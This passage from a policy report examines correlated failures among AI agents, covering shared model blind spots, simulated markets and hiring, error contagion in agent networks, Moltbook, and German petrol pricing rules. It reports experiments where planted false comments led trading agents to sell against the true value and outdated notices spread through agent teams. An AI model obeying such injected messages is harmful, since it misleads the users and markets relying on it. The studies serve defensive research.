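Models that share blind spots are also less useful for checking each other. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

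Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models came to share more weaknesses after further training on the outputs of the same larger model, which testing each model separately can miss.

### False information that reaches every agent

Ross and colleagues also let language models trade in a simulated market with a single share. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. The models receive an estimate of this value and trade alongside simple programs that buy and sell at random.

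When the information was sound, the price stayed closer to the true value as the agents' share of the traders increased. In markets without random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest gap, because it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong.

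The researchers then showed every agent eight false comments in every round. The comments claimed the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the share is worth 120 and its price is 100. An agent that follows the comments values the share at 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. With only agents in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku's and 68% for Gemini's. When the comments were neutral, all of the orders moved the price in the right direction.

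This is a serious failure, but the experiment was narrow. It used three random seeds per condition, compared with five in the market with sound information. The comments also included an instruction, so the result partly measures obedience. Most importantly for a diversity rule, each market contained only one kind of language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would do better. According to the paper's theory, mixing models would help little because all the agents read the same comments. But some models believed the comments more than others, and a model that ignored them would have bought while the others sold.

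### Games that reward a different answer

Trading agents may have good reasons to act alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) removed those reasons by asking 301 people and 16 language models 12 questions with no correct answer, such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others could earn a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest could earn one for differing from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

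| Partners | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive to differ, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly responded and matched its copy 93% of the time. The comparison with people is not quite equal, because people could earn a real dollar while the models only read that they would receive a "reward".

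Here, using two different models cut agreement from 27% to 8%. This result may differ from the exam results because accurate models have to converge on the right answers, whereas nothing forces different companies' models to prefer the same city. When the researchers asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, agreement fell to 12% between copies of the same model and 3% between different models. A firm that wants its agents to make more varied choices may therefore get much of that variety by changing how they choose, without buying from another provider.

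### Tests of using more providers

In hiring, a second or third model can make a large difference to applicants. Kim and colleagues used real résumés and job descriptions to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If all the firms use one model, they choose the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% got none. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion but left much more than random selection would have, although some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

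The firms had less to gain from variety. In a version where each firm hired one person, firms made the best hires when each used one of the newest models from five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. A rule that pushed firms towards older or weaker models for the sake of variety could leave them with worse employees.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses rule-based agents to simulate how AI agents that manage many people's savings can turn a fall in share prices into a crash if they all sell at once. Kohli based the correlation between the agents' views partly on the measurements by Ross and colleagues. In the simulation, 40% of the variation in an agent's views is specific to its client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all providers and 52% comes from the individual provider.

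If there are ten equal providers, two clients use the same one with probability 0.1. The correlation between their agents' views is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

so however many clients there are, their views vary together as much as those of 1/0.32 ≈ 3.1 independent investors. At the concentration of consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage, the number is 2.0. An unlimited number of equal providers would raise it only to 3.5.

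Kohli then tested several remedies with agents that manage 5% of the market. The main outcome is how far their own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table also shows the effect on clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls | Change in clients' returns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
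| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| A cap on the agents' total trading when it is heavy | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Using more providers did not reduce the worst falls, because an agent's views mostly determine which shares it buys and which it sells. Buying one company's shares and selling another's hardly moves the market as a whole. The large falls came from automatic safety rules, such as one that sells shares whenever prices become too volatile. Every agent sells on the same day if all clients have the same limit, but with different limits some sell earlier and others later or not at all.

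The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% in all 14 variations of the simulation. Its effect on returns was less certain. Estimates ranged from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of almost three, and none was clearly different from zero, so the simulation showed no measurable loss or gain for clients.

Having several providers did help when only one failed. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a false, pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

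These results depend heavily on how Kohli designed the agents. Half of them had a volatility rule and 30% had a rule that halved their shareholdings after a 15% loss, so unsurprisingly, changing such rules mattered. Real language models might instead all decide that the entire market is overpriced, and that shared view could directly cause the selling.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, used actual language models in a simulation where 50 agents each choose a trucking company, or carrier, every day for 30 days. Each of the 20 carriers can take only a few loads a day and raises its prices when it has to turn customers away. On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. Given the same set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same cheap and reliable one. It was a reasonable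 choice for any single customer, but the carrier could not serve them all.

The market corrected much of this by itself. Full carriers turned loads away, the favourite's price rose and agents tried other firms. By the last five days, the top three carriers received 46% of first choices, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. But the correction raised the average price customers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit.

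Dividing the customers among the three AI companies lowered the top three's share only from 46% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day lowered the share to 29% and doubled the customers' gains, because agents stopped asking for trucks that were already full. With five runs per remedy, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from mixing models.

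The choice of model still made a difference. Claude-only markets stayed between 25% and 31%, while Gemini-only markets reached 51%. The mixed market's 41% is close to the average of the three single-model markets, so there is no sign that variety itself helped. Moving every customer to Claude would have reduced concentration more, but it would also have made them all dependent on one provider.

Giving agents different information worked better than giving them different models. In some runs, each agent saw a random selection of the 20 carriers. With five carriers per list, the favourite appears on only a quarter of the lists, so most agents cannot choose it. Among the OpenAI agents, the top three carriers' share stayed between 26% and 31% with lists of up to ten carriers and rose to 43% when every agent saw all 20. Customers also gained more with shorter lists.

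Ezaki and colleagues gave all 50 agents the same instructions except for a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. Real firms would write their own instructions and connect their agents to different data, so the agents' choices would probably be less alike on the first day.

### What a diversity rule would have to measure

A rule that only required several providers would limit the damage when one fails. It would do much less about errors that good models share, or about agents that all react to the same news. A more useful rule would require the kind of difference that prevents the harm in question, and include a test of whether firms had achieved it.

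Cohen and colleagues showed that models trained on the same data can share its gaps, so preventing every lender or employer from rejecting the same person may require training their models on different data. A developer could check for such a gap by training a model several times on the same data. If nearly all the versions reject a qualified applicant, the developer needs new data.

A regulator could measure how often firms' systems make the same errors by collecting past cases with known outcomes and having each firm run them through its complete system, including its instructions and data sources. Suppose the cases include 1,000 borrowers who repaid their loans, and two banks' systems each wrongly reject 100 of them. If the errors were independent, about 10 borrowers would be rejected by both. If 60 are, a good borrower rejected by the first bank has a 60% chance of being rejected by the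 second, instead of 10%. Some overlap is unavoidable because certain cases are hard for everyone, so the regulator would need a baseline, such as how often human loan officers make the same errors as each other.

Such a test could build on existing audits, such as those New York City already requires for companies' hiring algorithms, though Kim and colleagues note that researchers have seldom examined correlations between different firms' systems. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret so that firms could not train on them. It would also have to set a minimum accuracy, because otherwise a bank could reduce the overlap by making extra mistakes at random. In Kohli's simulation, adding random noise to agents' views cost clients up to 2.3 percentage points a year and, at its strongest, made the worst falls 12% larger.

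If the concern is a market crash, agents' trades matter more than their reasoning. Kohli proposes an index that combines the daily variation in agents' total trading, market volatility and how strongly trades move prices. The index explained 56% of the variation in later market falls in simulated economies that were not used to fit it, while provider concentration explained none. Advice companies could jointly calculate the agents' total trading without revealing any client's trades. But the simulated economies all came from Kohli's own model, so a regulator would have to recalibrate the index with real trading data.

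Neither measure would be enough for the four shops, because their prices depend on how each agent responds to the others. A regulator would have to run the agents together in a simulated market, as Lee did. Separate tests can also mislead when agents can read one another's answers, because two systems that fail on different cases when working alone may make the same mistake once one accepts the other's output.

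## Experiments on who interacts with whom

Agents that read one another's messages can correct mistakes or pass them on, depending partly on which agents can communicate with each other. Researchers have varied this interaction topology in simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents and in small teams working on a shared task.

### How a population reaches agreement

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and each picks one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose a smaller amount if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and is not rewarded for agreement across the whole population.

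In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated this game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents followed fixed policies instead of running a language model. Earlier research had extracted these policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all now old models. A policy gives the probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, so the agents could not learn that a particular partner never changes its word.

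The researchers compared four networks. In the fully connected network, any two agents can interact. In the uneven network, half of the agents have four or five links and a few hubs have up to 100. In the near-even network, most agents have four or five links, and in the regular network, every agent has exactly four.

With three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the regular one. QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long in the regular network as in the fully connected one, depending on the words. Agents with four fixed partners can agree on one word while agents elsewhere agree on the other, and each group keeps confirming its own choice. More links shorten the delay. With 16 per agent, QwQ agents took at most 1.8 times as long as in the fully connected network.

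The same local agreements sometimes make wider agreement possible. Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old" in the fully connected network, but always did in the regular and near-even ones. This is probably because an agent that meets the whole population keeps a mixture of both words in its memory, whereas a small neighbourhood can settle on one word, which then spreads. When the researchers drew new partners before every meeting, the agents never agreed. The sparse networks hardly helped agents settle on "more" or "less".

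### How a minority overturns a convention

Passaro and colleagues also started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and replaced some of them with committed agents, which always use the other word. The table shows the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention in half of the runs, as a median across models and words.

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Near-even network |
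|---|---|---|
| Most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, 260 committed agents at the hubs typically had the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or about 3,500 at the edges. A rough calculation explains why. Every link is equally likely to be used, and the hubs have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6. Committed agents at the hubs therefore fill

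0.026 × 55/8.6 ≈ 17%

of all places in meetings. Those at the edges have about four links each and fill

0.349 × 4/8.6 ≈ 16%,

which is also the share for random positions. In the near-even network, all three shares come to about 13%. A regulator would therefore learn more from an agent's share of all exchanges than from the number of agents a firm runs.

Evening out the network made it harder to overturn the convention by targeting hubs, but easier to overturn it with randomly placed agents. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, though, because the average number of links also fell from 8.6 to 4.8. Results also varied widely around the medians. Some Llama conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while a few conventions changed only when every agent was committed.

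These thresholds do not apply to pricing, because a shop that undercuts its rivals wins customers, whereas a player in the naming game gains nothing by choosing a different name from the others.

### Errors in working teams

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. Some teams formed a chain, in which each agent hands its work to the next. Others formed a star around a manager, or a mesh in which agents broadcast messages to each other. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six teams, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and a reviewer did not reliably prevent this.

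In the two star-shaped teams, the infection rate was 100% in both teams when the error began with the manager, but 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other when it began with a worker. The manager is the hub of the star, so a worker's mistake spreads only if the manager accepts it.

A regulator could not judge a system by its shape alone. In a later test of two star-shaped teams with more persuasive false claims, the claims reached the final result in nearly every run of one team but in only a third to a half of the other team's runs. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), the predicted damage also depends on which agent's output the user relies on.

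Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied random failures instead. Teams of 10 to 20 agents answered questions, revised their answers after reading those of their contacts, and then voted. In every round, each agent had a certain chance, the failure rate, of giving a random answer. The researchers defined resilience as average accuracy across all failure rates, divided by accuracy without failures. For example, a team that gets 80% right without failures and averages 60% across the failure rates scores 0.75.

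In randomly drawn networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. Extra links mattered less after the researchers optimised the network and the agents' instructions. Ten optimised agents scored 0.81 on mathematics problems whether they had 10, 20 or 30 links between them. In the optimised design that the paper illustrates, every agent has the same number of links, while a competing method connected several agents to a single hub. Optimising for accuracy instead of resilience made the teams slightly less resilient.

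Niu and colleagues tested their theory of contagion on six agents running grok-4.3. They gave one agent a false claim and varied the number of links per agent. On average, a third of the direct contacts that received the claim accepted it, so the number accepting it rose from 0.67 with two links to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The claim eventually reached 20% of the other agents with two links and 33% with four or five.

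The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the one-third result. The researchers gave each agent reliability scores for its own source and for the claim, and the agents always followed the higher score. Two of the six agents had a source that scored below the claim, so they accepted it. The result confirms that extra links expose more agents to an error, but it doesn't measure how readily agents believe false claims without such scores.

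### When links help and when they harm

*ResMAS* and Niu and colleagues' experiment concern different faults and different ways of using messages, so their results are compatible, even though the first seems to support having more links and the second fewer.

Suppose an agent accepts whatever most of its contacts report, and each contact is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time with three contacts and 2% with nine. If the contacts all copied the same outdated file, so they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time regardless of the number of contacts.

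Now suppose that a single hearing can convince an agent, and that a third of the agents who hear a claim believe it. A false claim then convinces one other agent on average if its source has three contacts, and three agents if its source has nine contacts.

The random answers in *ResMAS* were unrelated to one another, so a vote could outweigh them. In the teams that Xie and colleagues tested, a single claim passed from agent to agent. An agent that receives the same claim from three others may treat it as independently confirmed, even though all three got it from the same source. Links between agents also help less if the agents run on models that make the same mistakes, as models in the exam experiments often did.

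*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared 1,408 cases in which messages were lost or garbled. Changing to a flat team structure rescued 19% to 27% of the tasks that had failed, while changing the language model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. For these faults, a rule about team structure would probably achieve more than a rule about using different models.

### Possible rules and their costs

The experiments suggest several rules for agent networks, but they tested only some of them.

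| Rule | Evidence in these studies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check messages before passing them on | Tested in small teams | More time and computing |
| Allow only listed routes between agents | Tested in small teams | Most runs gave no usable result |
| Limit the links of hubs | Inferred from simulations of two different networks | Slower agreement with most models |
| Limit how much each agent can send | Simulated | Probably less correction by others |
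| Partly isolate groups | Inferred | Fewer corrections from outside |
| Delay messages | Inferred | Waiting at every handoff |

The evidence is strongest for checkpoints. Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts messages and splits them into separate claims. It passes claims that the confirmed record supports and returns claims that the record contradicts to the sender. The settings differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The table gives averages over three teams, with time and tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) per usable result.

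| Protection | Runs with a usable result free of the false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Label unconfirmed claims and pass them on | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Verify unconfirmed claims from hubs only | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify all unconfirmed claims | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Allow only listed routes | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Verifying only the hubs' claims worked nearly as well as verifying everyone's and used about half the tokens. The program needed the power to stop messages. Without it, the program kept the false claim out of the final result in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% when there was no protection. A law that required agents to flag doubtful messages but not to stop them would therefore achieve little.

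A real company might find such a checkpoint harder to build. The program checked claims against a database the researchers had prepared, but a company may have no record showing that a notice is out of date. A checkpoint between two companies would also need access to messages that either might want to keep secret.

Restricting routes kept the false claim out in 76% of runs, but often by interrupting the work. This suggests that partial isolation could also disrupt work, although a less rigid version might do better. If 1,000 agents form ten groups of 100, each with one gateway to the rest, an error in one group cannot reach the other 900 agents unless the gateway passes it on. Each gateway is therefore a hub and needs a checkpoint. Isolated groups might also settle on incompatible conventions, like the booking and payment agents that treated tax differently.

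A delay gives a checkpoint time to work. Trading halts on stock exchanges work on a similar principle. In the mesh teams, the error had reached nearly everyone within three steps, so a slow check would have come too late. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at step two came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at step six after 3.9 rounds. A delay without a check would only postpone the spread. A ten-minute hold at each of six handoffs would also make the task an hour longer.

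The evidence for limiting how much each agent can send comes only from simulation. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents that readily accepted false claims. When every link carried the same amount of traffic, the chance of a large outbreak rose from 27% with 16 links per agent to 58% with 30. When each agent had a fixed amount of traffic to divide among its contacts, the chance stayed between 16% and 28% for every number of links tested.

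Who could impose these rules depends on who runs the network. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company that runs all the agents can redesign the network. A marketplace can make rules that its members agree to. The open internet has no central authority, so a rule would have to work through shared infrastructure, such as the protocols that agents use to find one another.

### Mapping real agent networks

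A regulator needs to know where the connections are before it can limit hubs or place checkpoints. The best public evidence comes from Moltbook, a site launched in January 2026 on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Meta agreed to buy it that March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, mapped 15,083 active accounts from the site's first 12 days. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. When one agent had commented on another's posts, the second had commented on the first's posts in only about 1% of cases. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a figure of about 20%. Part of the gap may arise because Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts and could collect at most 100 per post.

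The definition of a hub matters too. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) linked accounts that had reacted to the same post at about the same time. The top 1% of accounts held 12% of the links but 46% of the network's betweenness, which measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. A cap on each agent's links might therefore miss agents that connect separate groups.

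Hubs may also disappear before a regulator can act. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting within the 40 days studied. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents in Moltbook's daily networks. A limit based on last month's network map could therefore apply mostly to abandoned accounts. A regulator would need either to update the map frequently or to use a rule that applies automatically when an agent's traffic passes a threshold.

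Counting accounts can also hide who controls them. Mukherjee and colleagues list the same owner's handle for all ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion. If that listing is correct, the ten seemingly independent hubs are really one. A company could avoid a limit by dividing a busy agent's work among several accounts, unless the rule counted all of an owner's agents together.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that Moltbook does not verify whether an account is autonomous or run by a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that even the real agents follow files in which their owners set out beliefs and posting rules. Moltbook's structure may therefore reflect the agents' owners' choices as much as how the agents would behave elsewhere, and it is weak evidence about agents that trade, book travel or write software.

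Those networks are mostly private. Passaro and colleagues note that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. OpenAI ran all the agents, so it could in principle reconstruct the whole network. When agents from several companies choose one another, each company sees only its own part. The handoff logs that Srinivasan proposed as evidence of fault could supply the missing parts if they also recorded each agent's owner and the volume of traffic. A regulator would have to keep the resulting map confidential, because an attacker could use it to choose which agents to target.

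## Field evidence from petrol stations

Unlike activity in most agent networks, German petrol prices are public. Since 2013, stations have had to report each price change almost immediately to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, and apps show the prices to drivers. Economists can therefore observe about 15,000 real stations that monitor one another's prices all day. They have used the data to study pricing software and, since April 2026, a rule about when stations may raise their prices.

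### Higher margins when both stations use software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied pricing software that became widely available to German stations in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within a short period.

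Stations that adopted the software might differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station might buy it because a competitor has just closed. The researchers therefore based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on conditions in one town.

Margins rose after a station adopted the software only if it had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted but rose when both did. The 2020 version of the study estimated that increase at 28%, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10. The published version also reports that in places with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

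Tacit collusion would produce this pattern. If the software only estimated better how much drivers would pay, a station without competitors should have gained too. Margins took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the software, perhaps because the programs or their owners needed time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

The evidence is indirect. A brand that bought software might have changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time. The data also do not show whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor, which would make them more like RealPage's landlords than like the four shops. Experimenters can force a simulated pricing agent to cut its price, but the researchers could not do this with a station, so they could not tell whether the threat of retaliation kept margins high.

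Margins did not rise while only one of the two stations used the software, which is the most useful result for a regulator. Collina and colleagues' theory of independent sellers is consistent with this, although it guarantees only a small price reduction in a market with two sellers. A rule based on the result about margins would require at least one station in each town to go without the software. Germany instead regulated the timing of price increases, for a different reason.

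### Why noon could help or backfire

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The governing parties' bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (Bundestag, 2026), explains the rule as a response to the rise in oil prices caused by war in the Middle East and to drivers' complaints that prices often changed before they reached the station they had picked on an app. At the end of 2025, the average station changed its prices 22 times a day. The rule was not designed as a remedy for algorithmic pricing.

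It is still a structural remedy in the broad sense. Its supporters expected it to strengthen competition by encouraging drivers to compare stations. If the price on an app cannot rise before the driver arrives, comparing is more worthwhile, and a cheap station should win more customers.

In the price-war model, slower price changes also weaken collusion, because a rival takes longer to respond to a price cut. Suppose two stations each earn €500 a day at a high price, and one could earn almost €1,000 a day by slightly undercutting the other. The extra profit is only about €5 if the rival matches the cut within 15 minutes, but almost €500 if the rival has to wait a full day.

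Under the German rule, a rival can still match a price cut within minutes, so the rule does not create that delay, and it also makes cutting riskier. A station that lowers its price at 1 p.m. cannot raise it again until noon the next day, so if its rival matches the cut, both may earn less for 23 hours.

The rule also gives rivals a common moment to raise prices. Prices used to jump and then gradually fall several times a day, and the first station to raise its price risked losing customers until the others followed. Now each station can expect the others to raise their prices at noon too, and one that goes too high can lower its price within minutes.

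A station that sets its price too low cannot raise it until the next day. If it expects its costs to rise by 0 to 4 cents before then, it may add 3 or 4 cents at noon to cover the risk and remove them later if competition requires it. The bill's drafters acknowledged that firms might add such a risk premium, but expected that unlimited price cuts would preserve competition.

### Petrol margins after the rule began

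*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) is the first evaluation of the rule, written for the research institute ZEW and the Düsseldorf competition economists at DICE. It compares margins in the two weeks before and after 1 April, defining the margin as the pump price without taxes minus the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp trading region.

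The rule applied to every station at once, so there was no control group. The researchers used an interrupted time series, in which they projected the earlier level and trend of margins past the start date and measured how far actual margins departed from that projection. They compared each station with itself and adjusted for weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

Petrol margins rose by 5.7 cents a litre, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 to 8.3 cents. With value-added tax, that adds roughly €3.40 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The estimated increase for diesel was 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −2.6 to 7.3. That interval includes both no change and an increase as large as the one for petrol, so the diesel result is not evidence that the rule had no effect.

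Petrol margins rose slightly more at smaller chains. The increase was 6.7 cents at brands with fewer than 50 stations, 6.4 cents at medium-sized ones and 5.9 cents at those with 400 or more. Jung and colleagues suggest that large companies limited their increases because they attract more attention from regulators. Increases were also larger in southern Germany, where incomes are higher.

The main difficulty is separating the rule's effects from those of the fuel crisis. War had begun in Iran on 28 February, and oil prices were still moving sharply. The comparison period started on 18 March, one day after the date on the bill, so stations may already have been preparing for the rule. Easter fell in the first week after the rule took effect. The same package of laws strengthened the cartel office's powers over fuel wholesalers and under section 32f of the Competition Act, which allows remedies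 without an infringement.

Petrol margins might have risen even without the noon rule. In ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), Schildknecht notes that diesel prices had risen sharply before April while petrol prices were slower to adjust, so petrol margins may have been catching up. However, petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their 31 March level during the two weeks before the rule, then jumped as soon as it began. The sudden jump makes the rule a plausible cause, but two weeks of earlier data are not enough to rule out a coincidence.

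The federal government told parliament that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April and peaked again on 8 April, but then fell back to roughly its late-March level (Bundestag, *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets*, 2026). By contrast, Jung and colleagues found that the increase in petrol margins settled at just under 6 cents.

The two accounts may use different wholesale prices. The government also reported that wholesale petrol became more expensive relative to crude oil in early April and stayed that way. If the government used German wholesale prices, some of the extra margin that Jung and colleagues measured may have gone to refiners and wholesalers, whom the noon rule does not cover.

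Later data will not easily settle the question. The government reduced fuel taxes by about 17 cents a litre for two months from 1 May. The coalition then pushed through a second tax cut, lasting three months, in the autumn, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Hohe Spritpreise* (2026). An economist who compares margins in March and November would have to separate the effect of the noon rule from the effects of both tax cuts and the war.

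### Fewer price changes and larger swings

The rule made prices more predictable. According to the government, stations now change prices an average of 6 or 7 times a day, down from 20–22, and every change except the one at noon is a cut. The cartel office also found far fewer price fluctuations (*Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung*, 2026).

But the difference between the highest and lowest price of the day grew. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring association, analysed more than 14,000 stations and found record swings of 14.6 cents a litre for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel, up from previous records of 12.5 and 16.7 cents (DPA, *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*, 2026). ADAC attributes the swings to the risk premium that the bill's drafters had anticipated.

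A driver can save about €7.30 by filling a 50-litre tank with E10 just before noon instead of just after. Jung and colleagues' hourly estimates put the rule's effect on margins about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and 4 cents higher at noon than at midnight. If the midnight effect was close to the average increase of almost 6 cents, early-morning drivers paid roughly the same margin as before the rule, while drivers at noon paid almost 10 cents more.

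The effect on drivers' spending depends on when they buy, but the evaluation used posted prices, not sales. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, note that refuelling used to peak between 6 and 8 p.m. If most drivers keep that habit, they gain little from lower morning prices. When parliament consulted experts on the bill, Justus Haucap, a co-author of the evaluation, proposed 8 p.m. instead of noon, which would presumably make prices lowest during the evening peak.

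### Breaches and calls for repeal

The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time in the rule's first six weeks, according to DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The service excluded changes between 11:30 and 12:30 to allow for reporting delays. These breaches occurred even though a rule about timing should be easy to enforce, because stations report every price change to a central database.

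The number of offending stations overstates the problem. Mehr-Tanken counted about 17,000 such increases, or fewer than six per offending station over 41 days. The government put deviations in the first month at under 3% of all price changes, and well over 90% of those deviations fell between 11:30 and 12:30.

The independent stations' association blames the technology for late price increases. A new price has to pass through the till, the payment terminals, the price board and the pumps before the station reports it, and a slow connection or a customer who is still refuelling can delay this. The law allows fines of up to €100,000 for intentional or negligent breaches, but not for unforeseeable technical delays. An authority therefore has to ask why the price rose late, which raises some of the questions about fault that a structural remedy is meant to avoid.

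Germany's 16 states are responsible for enforcement. dpa-AFX's *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden* (2026) reports that the authorities in Schleswig-Holstein had opened no proceedings by early November, despite numerous breaches.

Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026) reports that just over two thirds of the stations surveyed by the independents' association wanted to abolish the rule completely. This is surprising if small and independent stations gained the most from it, as the evaluation suggests. They may have lost customers, spent more on compliance or paid more to their wholesalers, none of which the evaluation measured.

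Opposition has since spread. In September, Schleswig-Holstein brought the rule before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported on 4 December that most participants at an economics ministry meeting of interested groups also favoured abolition. The law requires the ministry to report on the rule after one year, and the government can suspend it earlier if parliament agrees.

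### Longer experience in Austria and Perth

Germany copied the rule from Austria, which has limited stations to one price increase a day since 2011. After fifteen years, the rule's effects there are still unclear. Rengier and Preetz, who advised an oil company while parliament was considering the German bill, report that some studies found positive effects, others found higher profit margins, and a 2025 study found no significant effect on prices.

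The evidence is weaker than even this summary suggests. Rengier and Preetz count a 2021 comparison by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert as favourable, but Jung and colleagues cite it as showing no clear effect on average prices. The two works cited for higher margins are a 2012 laboratory experiment co-authored by Haucap and a 2014 theoretical model by Martin Obradovits, not field studies of Austrian stations. In Obradovits's model, the stations' total expected profit does not change, but drivers are worse off because some go to the trouble of waiting for a lower price.

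Jung and colleagues point out that Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to be listed. German apps, by contrast, show every station. If Austria's rule did lower prices, these selective listings may be part of the reason.

Perth, Australia, restricts price cuts as well as increases. Since 2001, each station has had to submit its next-day price every afternoon and then keep that price for 24 hours. A rival therefore cannot respond to a price cut until the following day, a delay the German rule lacks.

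That did not prevent coordination. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, analysed 15 years of prices from every station in the city. They found that BP, one of the largest sellers, used price leadership and experiments to teach its rivals a common pattern. Eventually, prices jumped every Thursday, then fell by about 2 cents a day until the next jump. The change took about three years, and margins rose.

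The price-war model helps explain why a 24-hour delay had so little effect. One day's extra profit of almost €500 is small compared with the cost of a lasting price war, so a station that considers even the next few days would keep its price high.

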